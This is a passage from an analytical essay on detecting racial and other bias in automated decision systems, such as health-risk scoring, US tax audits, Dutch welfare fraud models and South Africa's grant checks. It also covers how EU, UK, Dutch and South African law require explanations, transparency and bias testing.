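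*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial program that US hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care. The program scored patients by how much it predicted they would cost in the coming year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. It did not use race. Patients with very high scores qualified automatically, and doctors considered those with fairly high scores.

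Sicker patients generally cost more, but Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. Because the program scored patients by predicted cost, it gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients. At the score that automatically qualified patients for extra care, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8.

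Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, so the program was well calibrated for its target. A feature attribution would have shown that past costs and treatments raised the score, as expected of a program that predicts costs. The researchers found the bias because they also had the patients' laboratory results and diagnoses, and could compare the scores with the patients' health.

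The researchers then trained versions of the model on other targets. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost and 27% when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. The developer confirmed the bias using its own data on 3.7 million patients and worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost and health, which reduced the disparity in illness by 84%. In 2024 a federal rule required hospitals and insurers with federal funding to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination by such tools.

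The correction depended on a judgment about the programme's purpose. If a hospital only wanted to control spending, cost would be the right target, and the lower scores of Black patients would be accurate. Few hospitals would defend that purpose in public, which is a good reason to require them to state what the programme is for. Such a statement is close to what Binns wants from a public justification, and a description of how the model calculates its scores would not provide it.

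### Which tax errors to look for

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not ask taxpayers for their race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), Elzayn, Smith and colleagues estimated race from first names, surnames and neighbourhoods, and checked the estimates against the race some people had stated when they registered to vote. Using about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, they found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The range reflects uncertainty in the race estimates.

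Most of the disparity arose among people who claimed the earned income tax credit, a payment to low-income workers. Black claimants faced more audits than others. The IRS selected many of these returns for audit by computer, without using race.

The IRS also audits a random sample of taxpayers, which let the researchers avoid the selective labels problem and simulate other ways of choosing whom to audit. The results depended heavily on the goal used to select taxpayers. Suppose one taxpayer has an 80% chance of owing an extra $500, and another has a 40% chance of owing an extra $10,000. An agency that wants to minimise fruitless audits will choose the first, although it can expect $400 from that audit and $4,000 from the other. In the simulations, selecting returns by the total tax underpaid would not have led to more audits of Black taxpayers, but minimising fruitless audits or concentrating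 on wrongly claimed credits would have.

Returns that report business income are harder to audit, and the agency limited how many of them it selected among people who claimed the credit. This limit also contributed to the disparity because it shifted audits toward claimants with simpler returns, who were more often Black.

In May 2023 the IRS commissioner told Congress that the agency's initial work supported the finding of a racial gap in audit rates. Later that year the agency said it would greatly reduce audits focused on the earned income credit and similar credits, and test changes to how it selects returns for audit. Checking whether the gap has closed would require estimating taxpayers' race again, because tax returns don't record it.

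### Who found the bias, and how

Nobody in these cases discovered a bias by reading the explanation of a single decision:

| System | Who found the bias | By what means | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Check, Amsterdam | The city, and journalists in the case of parents | Outcome audits before and during use | The city removed inputs, reweighted the data and finally ended the project |
| Rotterdam's fraud model | City auditors, then journalists | A review of the inputs, then tests on the model and its data | The city changed the inputs four times, then stopped using the model |
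| Dutch childcare benefits | Parents, their lawyer, journalists, politicians and a regulator | Complaints, documents and the regulator's access to the system | The tax authority abandoned the model, and the state compensated parents |
| UK benefit advances | The department, with a charity making the result public | An outcome audit, released on request | The department kept the model, with staff reviewing its flags |
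| COMPAS | Journalists | An outcome audit based on public records | The developer defended the score and kept selling it |
| US health programme | Researchers working with hospital data | An outcome audit using a second outcome, illness | The developer helped to test a better target |
| US tax audits | Researchers working with tax data | An outcome audit using estimated race | The tax agency promised fewer audits of people who claim certain credits |

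Explanations in a broader sense were still useful. In Amsterdam and Rotterdam, people who saw which inputs the models used could object to age and literacy without measuring their effects. In the childcare case, a list of inputs alone would have revealed that nationality was used. In the two cases where the target was badly chosen, the most valuable information was what the model predicted, which can be stated in one sentence and requires no technical method.

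Finding the bias also did not guarantee a remedy. The department in London and the developer of COMPAS both knew about the disparities and carried on, while Amsterdam gave up a model whose bias remained uncertain. These decisions depended less on the evidence than on what the people in charge thought they could defend.

### The systems that nobody could examine

All seven cases come from systems that someone managed to examine, and such systems are unlikely to be typical. Lighthouse Reports contacted dozens of cities, and only Rotterdam handed over its model, its code and, by mistake, its training data. Feathers (2023) notes in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that most municipalities are less forthcoming. Amsterdam was open from the start, but at the time it was confident that it had built a fair system.

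The record therefore can't show what share of public systems are biased. Journalists choose systems that look suspicious, which would make the share in the record too high. Agencies with something to hide may refuse access, which would make the known cases milder than the unknown ones. Some agencies don't know whether their own systems are biased. Lighthouse Reports learned from CNAF, the French social security agency, that the agency had never audited its risk model for bias. When a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a national system for detecting fraud, no one had been able to measure whether it was biased.

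The same problem affects the comparison between audits and explanations. Outsiders can sometimes get a system's results but rarely the model, so outcome audits will dominate the public record even if explanations work well for developers. If a developer notices an improper input on a chart and deletes it before launch, there is no scandal to report. The public knows about the changes Amsterdam made on the Participation Council's advice only because the city documented the whole project.

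Privacy law also limits access. Amsterdam could not share individual records with the journalists, so they sent the city their tests, and officials ran them on the real data and returned only totals. These covered eight ways of dividing applicants into groups, three sets of data, and the model before and after reweighting. The journalists had to trust the officials, who could not exactly reproduce some of the city's earlier results. Even so, the tests showed that the model disadvantaged parents, which the city had not checked for.

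Public registers give more limited access. According to NL Digital Government, the Dutch government presents its Algorithm Register, where authorities describe the algorithms they use, as a way to regain trust after the childcare scandal. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) wants registration to be mandatory and municipalities to publish their impact assessments. But register entries can be incomplete. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry on Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists the system as out of use. It still describes the model as treating groups more equally than caseworkers on almost all sensitive characteristics, and does not mention what happened in the pilot.

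## What the law requires and how courts have applied it

Rotterdam could withhold its training data from journalists, and the department in London could keep using its model without testing it for bias by race. Laws can restrict such choices by requiring an agency to explain a decision to the person it affects, publish how its system works, or test the system for bias. The invented city would explain its decision in a letter to the claimant, publish a description of its model, and test for bias with an outcome audit. It could meet any one of these duties and fail the other two. The letter could be accurate even if nobody had compared flag rates between ethnic groups, and the city could run a thorough audit without telling the claimant anything.

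### International principles and treaties

The best-known international texts on AI cover both explainability and human rights. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. They ask those who build and use AI to respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and to give people harmed by a system enough information to challenge its output. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a similar recommendation in 2021, which adds that transparency may have to be weighed against privacy and security. Neither text is binding, so a claimant could not sue a city for ignoring them, but lawmakers borrow from both.

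The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU and oversees the European Convention on Human Rights, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. It binds the states that ratify it, but only after five have done so, including three Council members. These states must ensure that people can get enough information to contest decisions that significantly affect their human rights, and that AI systems respect equality. They can decide how to do this, so a claimant would normally rely on national or EU law instead.

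### Decisions that a machine makes alone

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision. Articles 13 to 15 also entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

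In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice limited how far organisations can avoid these rules by having an employee sign off each result, which the word "solely" seems to allow. The case concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a score itself counts as an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The same reasoning might apply to the city's officials if they investigated everyone above a certain score. It would be less likely to apply if they read each file and often disagreed with the model's scores.

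### The refused phone contract

The leading ruling on what counts as meaningful information is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the company had assessed her, it said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit, which made the refusal harder to understand.

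An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company owed CK a better answer. The company added nothing, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK went to court again. This time the court appointed an expert, who thought that CK needed four things:

- the personal data that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
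- the mathematical formula
- the value that the company had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert added that the company should also list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

The Court of Justice put more weight on whether CK could understand the explanation. It held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. The Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the real assessment differed from the one CK had received, the company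 also had to explain the difference.

The ruling therefore requires a faithful explanation and suggests a counterfactual test as one way to give it. The city could write to the claimant that her score was 0.62, that it would have been 0.45 with the missing payslip, and that a score of 0.45 would not have led to an investigation. She could act on that more safely than on a feature attribution. But the city would choose which changes to report, so it could truthfully describe the effect of the payslip and omit that removing the word "mosque" would also have lowered her score. The city would have to tell her which of her data the model used, including her letter, but the ruling does not clearly oblige it to report the effect of a single word.

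Dun & Bradstreet also argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal one. The Court of Justice ruled that a country cannot decide the matter in advance for all cases. A company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret, or other people's data, must give the information to a regulator or court. The regulator or court, rather than the company, then weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see.

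The same procedure covers the expert's list of other people's scores. That list is the only item in the dispute that could have revealed a pattern across groups, but it was meant to check whether the explanation given to CK was true. The ruling does not entitle her to a comparison of scores between men and women or between neighbourhoods.

### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains all three duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include many systems that public authorities use to decide on essential benefits, as well as systems for hiring and credit scoring. Article 86 lets a person ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It applies if the decision significantly affects her and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions that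 an official made herself after considering the model's output. The Act also requires public authorities to register their high-risk systems in an EU database. Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps against them.

Most of these rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a new date of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as welfare, hiring and credit. Under that timetable, developers do not yet have to comply with Article 10 as of December 2026.

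It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. It is not in the part of the Act that the negotiators postponed, so read literally it has applied since August. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define these are in the postponed part. A claimant who invoked Article 86 today could expect the city to reply that its model is not yet legally high-risk. She would do better to rely on the GDPR if the model effectively made the decision, but if an official made it, she may have to wait until the postponed rules apply.

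### Why bias tests can conflict with privacy

To check whether its system flags some ethnic groups more often than others, Amsterdam has to know who belongs to which group. The GDPR generally prohibits organisations from processing data on ethnic origin, religion, health and several other characteristics unless an exception applies. The prohibition guards against real risks, since officials could misuse a register of claimants' ethnicity and a leak could put people in danger, but it also makes discrimination by the system harder to detect. Sex, age and nationality are not on the GDPR's list, so it is easier to test for bias on those characteristics. Amsterdam compared applicants by nationality and sex, but nationality is a poor guide to ethnicity there because many people from minorities are Dutch citizens.

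An office that has no data on ethnicity can estimate it from names and addresses, as researchers did for US tax audits. Mistakes in the estimates tend to make the bias look smaller. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, the model flags 20% of A and 15% of B, and the estimates put one person in five in the wrong group. Among 1,000 people labelled A, 800 belong to A and 200 to B, so the model flags 160 + 30 = 190 (19%). Among 1,000 people labelled B, it flags 120 + 40 = 160 (16%). The gap appears to be three percentage points instead of five.

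If the groups are equal in size and a share *e* of each is mislabelled at random, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (1 − 2*e*). The office could correct for this if it knew *e*, but to find *e* it needs to know the real ethnicity of at least some people. The correction also fails if the mistakes are not random. For example, members of group A with typical names may live in different neighbourhoods from those who are mislabelled because of their names.

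Article 10 of the AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data in exceptional cases, if they cannot detect and correct bias with other data, such as synthetic records, and the processing is strictly necessary for that purpose. They must restrict access to the data, keep it from other organisations and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The Digital Omnibus moves this permission into the Act's general provisions, which are not postponed, and extends it to organisations that use AI systems. Under the amended rules, the city could run the test itself instead of depending on the developer.

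This is only a permission, so an agency that doesn't want to know can choose not to use it. It also doesn't help when nobody has collected the data. Some claimants will refuse to tell a welfare office their religion, and those who most fear discrimination may be the most likely to refuse. A statistics office that already holds such data could link it to the city's records and return only the totals, so caseworkers would never see an individual's ethnicity.

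### When an official signs the decision

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since amended its version. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) describes the safeguards that have applied since 5 February 2026 to significant decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data. The organisation must tell people about such a decision and let them respond to it, challenge it and have a human step in. These safeguards do not apply if a human was meaningfully involved, even if AI materially influenced the outcome.

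That exception matters in the UK's checks on benefit advances, where a claimant can use the new safeguards if the staff review is a formality, but not if staff seriously consider her request. This rule rests on the assumption that a conscientious official protects her about as well as the safeguards would. Experiments on human reviewers give little support to that assumption when the problem is bias.

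Huq argues that an older rule can fill part of the gap. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, an education secretary had ordered a newly elected council to go ahead with its predecessor's plan to abolish selective grammar schools. He believed the council had too little time to select pupils, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, but he had not established whether the council could manage without them. The case is now authority for the rule that officials must take reasonable steps to obtain the information they need for a decision. In Huq's view, a public body that relies on an AI system must therefore also inquire into whether the system is suitable and reliable. The city's officials would need to know how often the model is wrong about claims like the one in front of them, but they would not need to understand its calculations.

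No court has yet adopted this proposal, and the duty is weak because courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries it made. The legal scholar Paul Craig suggests stricter review where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq replies that the existing test can become more demanding without being changed, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more it needs to know about it.

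British equality law goes further on testing. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition, partly because the force had never tried to establish whether the software was biased by race or sex. The claimant did not have to prove that it was. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential, but the court held that this did not release the force from its own duty to check.

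### The Dutch ruling on SyRI

A Dutch court had taken a similar approach to secrecy a few months earlier. The case concerned SyRI, a system that linked the records of several government bodies to find people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. The Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the legislation behind the system violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

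The legislation allowed SyRI to use 17 categories of data, which were so broad that the court could hardly think of any personal data they left out. The system awarded points for each risk indicator, with more points for indicators less likely to occur by chance. If someone's total passed a threshold, analysts reviewed the case and could file a risk report. Other agencies could use the report for up to 20 months, and police and prosecutors could ask about it, but nobody had to tell the person that it existed.

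The state kept the indicators and the model secret, arguing that people would otherwise adjust their behaviour. It gave a few examples, such as a person who rents several lock-up garages and registers several vehicles within a short time. It also told the court that SyRI was a simple decision tree that compared facts and did not learn from data. The court answered that the state had given it no information with which to check this description.

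The civil society groups that brought the case argued that SyRI stigmatised poor neighbourhoods. The state had used it only in what it called problem districts. If officials look harder in one district, they find more irregularities there, which then seem to justify looking again. The court did not consider this choice of districts unlawful in itself. But it saw a risk that a system with so much data would make connections based on bias, for example against people with low incomes or an immigrant background. The court could not tell whether the safeguards were enough to prevent this, because it did not know the indicators or how the model worked. The analysts' review did not reassure the court either, since nobody outside knew how the analysts made their selection.

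The court accepted that fraud was a serious problem and that the state could link data to fight it, but objected to the balance the legislation struck. It found the use of SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable", and no independent body reviewed in advance whether each project needed all the data it combined. The court therefore declared that the legislation had no binding effect. According to Privacy First, one of the claimants, the state did not appeal.

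The court did not find that SyRI was biased, but it held the lack of evidence against the state, because the state had the information that could have settled the question. This principle is useful for systems that outsiders cannot audit, since an agency could win by revealing nothing if claimants bore the burden of proof.

The court wrote that the legislation needed either insight into the model or further legal safeguards to make up for the lack of it, which is narrower than a general duty to publish algorithms. Oversight by an independent inspectorate with full access to a secret model, similar to what Lazar proposes for sensitive systems, might therefore be enough. The court left open whether SyRI made automated decisions as the GDPR defines them, although it found that a risk report significantly affects a person's private life. Dutch cities continued to use risk models in welfare after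 the ruling. Rotterdam used its own until 2021, and Amsterdam ran a pilot three years after the ruling.

### South Africa's relief grants

The South African case concerns a much simpler system that affects millions of people. In 2020 the government introduced a monthly grant of 350 rand, since raised to 370 rand (about $23), for adults who cannot support themselves. Under rules from 2022, people could apply only online. Software then compared their details with government databases and checked their bank accounts. Applicants whose deposits in a month exceeded the income limit, now 624 rand, got nothing for that month.

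In the High Court of South Africa's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), Judge Leonard Twala found both the database check and the bank check unreasonable and unconstitutional. The databases were out of date and still listed people as taxpayers, students or recipients of unemployment insurance long after this had stopped being true. The government expected applicants to get its records corrected. The bank check counted every deposit as income, whatever it was for. If a woman earned 400 rand in a month and let a neighbour without a bank account receive 300 rand through hers, the check would count 700 rand as her income and reject her, although her own income was well below the limit. The agency that runs the grant had described the bank check as a blunt instrument.

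An appeal could not correct such mistakes, because the rules did not allow applicants to submit new evidence. Even with a full explanation ("your deposits exceeded 624 rand"), the woman would have had no way to prove that 300 rand of the money belonged to someone else. The government conceded in court that the appeal process was too narrow, but defended the checks as necessary to prevent fraud in a scheme of this size. The Treasury called the bank check the most reliable proof of income available.

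The judge defined income as money that a person regularly receives from work, business or investments. He struck down the database and bank checks, the ban on new evidence and the requirement to apply online, along with rules on the size and funding of the grant. He also concluded that the government had designed the barriers to save money. The government had estimated that 18.3 million people were eligible but budgeted for 10.5 million.

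It is harder to say how many people the automation itself excluded. Between March and April 2022, when the new rules took effect, approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, attributes the fall to the new digital process. But the rules also lowered the income limit from 595 to 350 rand, which would have excluded many people even if officials had checked every application by hand.

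The ruling is not yet final. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026. *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the Treasury put the cost of expanding the grant at up to 139 billion rand a year, and that one judge asked whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the court had not given its judgment by 25 November. About eight million people were receiving the grant then.

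The rule in this system was simple enough to state in a sentence, so no one needed explainable AI to find its fault. The evidence came from the agency's own reports and from affidavits in which people described how the checks had wrongly excluded them. On equality, the judge was concerned that the state treated these applicants worse than applicants for other grants. The case was not about bias between ethnic groups or between men and women.

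### Whether people use these rights, and what they find

There is little systematic evidence on how often people ask for explanations of automated decisions, but the cases suggest why the number may be low. People flagged by SyRI did not know that they had anything to ask about. Few people would persist as long as CK, who was still trying to get a proper answer about a contract worth €10 a month more than five years after an Austrian court had ruled in her favour.

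According to claimants' figures reported in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026), South Africa's database checks wrongly excluded people at a rate of 33%, and 99% of appeals failed. The appeal tribunal could see only what the agency had already seen, so it had little chance of noticing a wrong record, though the high failure rate does not prove that the appeals were justified.

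A Finnish case uncovered bias against a protected group, which neither *Dun & Bradstreet* nor the South African case did. In 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal considered the complaint of a man whom a company had refused credit for an online purchase. When he asked why, he learned only that the company had used a statistical score. The Non-Discrimination Ombudsman took the case to the tribunal, and it emerged that the score depended partly on sex, first language, age and place of residence. The man would have received the credit if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish. The tribunal ruled this discriminatory and prohibited it.

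One refusal could expose this bias because the score used sex and language directly, giving every man and every Finnish speaker fewer points. A full explanation of one person's score therefore also showed how sex and language affected everyone else's. If the company had used only proxies, such as shopping habits, the same kind of explanation would have looked harmless. The man's own request for reasons did not uncover the bias, which came to light only through a public body with the power to demand the details.

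### Checking official explanations by machine

Most people never challenge the explanations they receive, but an agency or watchdog could check all of them automatically. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) proposes a way to do this and tests it on CalFresh, California's food assistance programme. The method checks whether the reason in the official letter would legally justify the decision, made by either a person or a machine. It does not try to explain how a system reached its decision.

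A language model first translates the programme's regulations into logical rules, each linked to the section it comes from. It then translates the reason in the letter into the same form. A program called a solver checks whether the rules, the letter and the facts of the case contradict each other. In one case, the county ended a single person's benefits because her income of $2,678.41 ($728.11 in earnings and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits) was above the $2,082 limit. The reason fits the rule, so the letter passes. If the letter had given the same reason for approving her benefits, the solver would have reported a contradiction and named the section on income limits.

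The system classified about 98% of the test cases correctly. It was less reliable at naming the relevant section, scoring 0.83 for rules on citizenship and 0.51 for rules on income, where 1 is perfect.

However, the test was easy. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla took 50 letters from appeal records and created the faulty examples by reversing the decision while leaving the reason unchanged, so a letter might approve someone because she earns too much. Real agencies rarely make that mistake. They are more likely to forget a deduction, count income from the wrong month or cite a rule that has an exception. The test also treated the original letters as legally sound, although someone had appealed each decision. It therefore shows that the method can catch a plain contradiction, but not how many real letters are defective.

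A solver's result also depends on how someone has translated the law for it. In South Africa, a letter that rejected an applicant because of her deposits would have passed under the government's reading of "income" and failed under the judge's. A solver can check millions of letters against either definition, but it cannot determine which is legally correct.

A valid letter would also not rule out bias in how the model selected the claimant's file. The method could still help with a different kind of unfairness if it added a comparison between groups, as Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla suggest. If letters to group A were legally defective twice as often as letters to group B, the explanations themselves would be biased, and no claimant could see this from her own letter.
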